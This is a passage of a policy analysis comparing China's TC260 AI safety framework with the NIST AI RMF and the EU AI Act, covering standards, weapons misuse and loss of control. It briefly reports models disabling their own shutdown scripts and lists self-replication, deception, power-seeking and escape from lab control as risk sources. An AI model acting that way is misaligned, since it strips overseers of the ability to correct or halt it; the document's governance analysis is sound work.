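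In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered an explanation that covers both audiences. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw model safety as a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has more reason to worry about them and more to gain from showing foreign customers and governments that it does. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". Version 3.0 came out shortly before the meeting with Trump, but that doesn't settle the question, because Cybersecurity Week takes place every September.

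### From framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer expected China to quickly turn the framework into binding standards and regulation. They cited the draft *AI Safety Standards System*, TC260's January 2025 plan for the standards needed to implement version 1.0. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force.

However, the labelling standards are poor evidence that the framework drives regulation. The CAC published its draft labelling rules five days after Framework 1.0 came out, so officials must have been working on them already. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on generative AI services that Colville examined, is also poor evidence, because TC260 had issued the requirements behind it just over six months before the framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security, like their drafts, focused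 on current harms rather than frontier risks.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, reached a similar view of the wider field in December 2025. It found that China's generative AI standards centre on political content and that their publication is often delayed. The follow-up to version 2.0 supports the finding about delay. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading, but in April 2026 it still listed the grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year. That spring it also had not yet updated its standards plan to match version 2.0.

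The work TC260 did quickly was not always about frontier risk. In September 2025 it issued guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents. Responding to a loss of control over an AI system would require similar guidance, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

Agents may turn out differently. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Concordia AI judged that most of the report concerned near-term problems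 such as data leaks, but saw some worry about loss of control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene. Concordia AI has since joined the working group it reports on.

On 1 July 2026 TC260 followed with a practice guideline on deploying, running and retiring agents securely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The framework probably explains only part of this burst of work. Concordia AI says official attention surged because of OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China early in 2026 and prompted warnings from the industry ministry, the national cyber emergency team and the Ministry of State Security. TC260 was already preparing agent standards before then, but the popularity of an insecure product seems to have sped up the work.

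New binding rules mostly cover other subjects. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners for minors. An earlier draft required human staff to take over a conversation in emergencies such as a user's suicidal thoughts, but the final text has a looser duty to intervene. The industry ministry and nine other bodies also required universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, with an extra expert review for certain high-risk projects. Legal scholars have proposed general AI laws, some covering extreme risks, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing one yet.

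Officials' treatment of open-weight models shows how they weigh the risks when a decision has commercial consequences. Openness has helped Chinese models spread around the world. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster inferred from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. But the Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce tiered rules for such models, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release.

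The framework could also gain some force without becoming law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Courts may also need a benchmark. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has said a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Judges will have to decide what adequate care means for an agent, and TC260 has already listed the risks that a careful company should have known about.

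## Comparison with the NIST framework and the EU AI Act

Outside analysts often explain Framework 1.0 by comparing it with two Western documents. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the US standards institute. The EU AI Act is a law that entered into force in August 2024, with duties that take effect in stages. Framework 1.0 names loss of control as a risk but does not oblige anyone to act on it. The NIST framework does not name the risk, but it gives better advice than Framework 1.0 on stopping a dangerous system. Only the EU AI Act requires companies to address loss of control, and that duty applies only to developers of the most capable models.

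### What lawyers and analysts concluded

Writing for the law firm Haynes Boone, Mark (2024) noted in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* that China's framework was not the first of its kind. Mark compared some of its key concepts with NIST's and described the EU AI Act as the most comprehensive legal framework for AI. Mark considered the Chinese framework non-binding "yet helpful" guidance.

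Zhang noted that TC260 and the EU both start from risk management, but thought the EU's version "seems to be more mature" because it sorts AI by level of risk. Al-Maamari's *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes the Act's four tiers. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and critical infrastructure, and asks much less of the other two tiers. TC260 had no comparable system of tiers in 2024.

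The tiers are harder to apply in practice. Al-Maamari cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe of more than 100 AI systems, which classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not place the other 40%. The tiers also have little to do with extreme risks, because they sort systems by what people use them for. That works for a hiring tool but not for a general-purpose model that could help both a chemist and a terrorist. Loss of control belongs under the separate rules that EU legislators wrote for the most capable general-purpose models. Zhang is right about maturity, but those rules, which the comparison does not discuss, are better evidence for it.

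ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, compared the Act with Framework 2.0, which by then had five risk levels of its own. It thought China went further on human control because TC260 wanted designers to include safety thresholds and stop switches. This is doubtful, because TC260 only recommends the switches, while Article 14 of the Act already requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar.

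Sheehan and Singer considered NIST's framework a closer match to China's than the EU AI Act, because both frameworks offer non-binding guidance. They dated NIST's framework to 2022, but NIST was still circulating drafts that year and released the final version in January 2023. They also expected China to move from guidance to binding rules "much faster" than the United States.

They are probably right about the relative speed. TC260 has been slow to write its standard on risk grading, and a Chinese standard with the prefix GB/T is formally only recommended until a regulator relies on it, but NIST has moved even less. Almost four years on, NIST still describes its *AI Risk Management Framework* as voluntary on the framework's web page and reports that a revision is in progress. American states can give such a guide legal weight without NIST's help. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026,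 for example, offers companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

### The three texts side by side

| | Framework 1.0 | NIST AI RMF and its 2024 generative AI profile | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None; voluntary | Binding law with fines |
| How risks are sorted | By source: the technology or its use | Each organisation ranks its own by likelihood and severity; the profile lists 12 | Four tiers by use, plus separate rules for general-purpose models |
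| Who has duties | Nobody; advice for developers, service providers, key-sector users and the public | Nobody; advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI | Providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others |
| Computing threshold | Proposed for registration, with no figure | None | 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Weapons misuse | Named; limit features, trace end use, filter training data | Named in the profile; test models, review training data | Named in recital 110; developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk |
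| Loss of control | Named; emergency controls in key sectors | Not named; plans to halt or deactivate systems | Named in recital 110; developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk |

Zhang also thought Chinese legislators should learn from the range of parties the EU covers, and consider the government's obligations as well as those of developers, providers, users and distributors. In 2024, TC260 did not write guidelines for government as a regulator. It listed government departments among the "users in key areas", who all received the same advice about passwords and backups.

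### NIST: how to stop a system, but not why it might resist

NIST organises its advice under four functions. *Govern* means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for what. *Map* means working out where an organisation will use a system and what could go wrong, then making a first decision on whether to go ahead. *Measure* means testing the system and tracking the risks, and *manage* means deciding which risks matter most and acting on them.

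The NIST framework never describes an AI that copies itself or seeks power, but an organisation worried about one could use several of its provisions. Under "measure", the organisation should show that a system can "fail safely" and write down any risk it cannot measure. Under "manage", provision 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and for people assigned to use them. In a passage on setting priorities, NIST goes further and advises that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

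Unlike TC260's emergency controls, NIST's advice to stop when there is catastrophic risk covers models still in development, in any sector. But it has a large gap, because NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, so a laboratory that sees no catastrophic risk in its own model has no reason to stop.

In July 2024, about six weeks before TC260 released Framework 1.0, NIST published a companion to its own framework that applies the four functions to generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile, omits loss of control because it covers only risks for which evidence existed at the time. It leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems." TC260 included loss of control in Framework 1.0 despite the same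 lack of evidence.

Both choices are defensible. NIST's choice keeps its guide practical, but the guide goes out of date when the evidence changes. In Framework 3.0, TC260 cites the sort of evidence that NIST was waiting for, such as cases of models disabling their own shutdown scripts.

The profile still gives more detail on shutting systems down. NIST suggests protocols for deactivating a system, specific criteria for when to do so, and a plan to halt development of a system whose risk is unacceptable. Loss of control is not among the profile's 12 risks, so these suggestions appear under others, mainly information security. TC260's closing table has a row for loss of control but lists almost nothing in it.

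The two texts are much closer on weapons. The first risk in the profile is that AI could make it easier to obtain information or design abilities for CBRN weapons. NIST is cautious about the size of this danger, citing research that found language models gave "minimal assistance" with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. It still recommends that developers plan tests for CBRN and offensive hacking risks before they develop a highly capable model, and that they involve national security professionals where a system might raise such risks. TC260 recommends no such tests. Both want developers to look for weapons material in training data, but TC260 asks them to exclude it strictly, while NIST asks for "reasonable measures" to find it and, where appropriate, remove it.

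Comparing China only with NIST also leaves out the American rules that come closest to requiring action on loss of control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes binding rules from two states. California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents, including events involving loss of control, and New York's RAISE Act gives companies about 72 hours to report. At the federal level, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing.

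### The EU: from a recital to a duty

The EU AI Act addresses loss of control partly in Recital 110 of its preamble. The recital lists dangers that legislators had in mind when they wrote about systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. These include difficulty controlling models that do not fit human intentions, models that copy themselves or train other models, lower barriers to CBRN weapons, and offensive hacking. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the Act's binding articles.

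Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. The Act thus puts into practice the kind of register that TC260 only outlined in 2024.

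Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The article does not mention loss of control, but those words appear in the recital and in the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that a company must always examine: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a research organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, wrote a sample safety policy for an imaginary developer that shows what this could mean in practice. An earlier version drew mainly on the Code's third draft. The sample defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down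 a model" and lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

In 2024, TC260 also listed self-replication and power-seeking, so the two descriptions overlap. But TC260 included self-awareness, which no one knows how to test for, and left out deception, which testers can look for. The definition in the sample also covers what people can still do to the model, which a company can check.

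Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and Meta declined in July 2025. The duties in Article 55 apply either way, so a company that does not sign has to show the Commission by other means that it meets them. Framework 1.0 and NIST's guide are also voluntary, but neither is backed by legal duties.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Al-Maamari gives August 2027 as the date when the whole Act applies, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The proposal did not change the start dates for general-purpose models.

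As of December 2026, the EU requires action on loss of control, but the Commission has been able to punish failures to act for only four months. One weakness of the rules is that, under the Code, companies largely decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, much as they do under NIST's guide, although an EU regulator can challenge their decision. Another is that the duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market. It is less clear how far they cover models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories, where a system might first try to escape control.

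### Whether agreement on risks means much

Two further works compare the United States and China more broadly and find more common ground than the differences in legal force would suggest.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents in their original languages. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They collected the documents in April 2024, so the sample includes TC260's February requirements but not Framework 1.0.

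The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and a lack of transparency for users. It was moderate on most others, including bias, poor cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities. It was weak on privacy. Within dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues called the overlap on CBRN weapons "quite strong". They found some Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human control, but this was "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

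Chinese and American documents framed the problem differently even on weapons. A Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same group as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon compared with what they could already find on the internet. TC260's Framework 1.0 came out a few months after the study's analysis ended. Its entry on weapons is closer to the American framing because it concerns AI reducing the skill that non-experts need.

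The finding on loss of control has held up less well. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and some of the rest came from company papers. NIST's profile, the main American guidance, was published just after the analysis ended and does not mention loss of control. TC260's framework, the main Chinese guidance, followed six weeks later, in September 2024, and does mention it. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the study.

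A harder problem is that the method gives equal weight to a company white paper, a voluntary guide and a binding regulation. When NIST and a Chinese ministry define reliability in similar words, that counts as strong overlap, whether or not either can make companies act on it. The study's results hint at this problem. The two countries overlapped less on governance than on risks, and the areas of weak overlap included risk assessments, information disclosure and legal liability, which are some of the main ways governments turn concerns into obligations.

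The GCSP article makes a stronger claim, that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. It lists four: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. The list comes from a Strategic Foresight Group report that was due out three days after the article and proposed a global compact on these dangers, so the article is partly an argument for that compact.

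The article's claim about the four risks is fairly accurate as a description of which risks governments name. Framework 1.0 has entries on all four, if "cognitive warfare" counts as manipulation, and the EU's Code lists nearly the same set, but NIST's profile has nothing on the fourth. The article's heading describes these as risks that "nobody disputes", although its text describes the fourth as the most debated.

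The GCSP article is less reliable on rules. It describes a rough consensus forming around a computing threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, and places a tier in "China's TC260 framework" near the lower figure. However, Framework 1.0 gives no such figure, and the grading system that TC260 added in 2025 does not use computing power. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations also falls outside the range.

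The article also counts several very different measures as agreement on testing models before release, including a policy that Shanghai AI Lab wrote for itself with Concordia AI, Trump's voluntary scheme, and the EU AI Act. The lab can rewrite its policy and American developers can decline to take part, but a developer that skips the tests in Europe can be fined.

This may not matter much for some purposes. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted the American and Chinese governments to discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to keep the most advanced ones away from terrorists. Officials could compare tests of whether models can help make bioweapons without having the same laws, or any laws, on the subject. The GCSP article proposes a common deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. That would be harder to achieve, because Framework 1.0 only asks service providers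 to report incidents "promptly".
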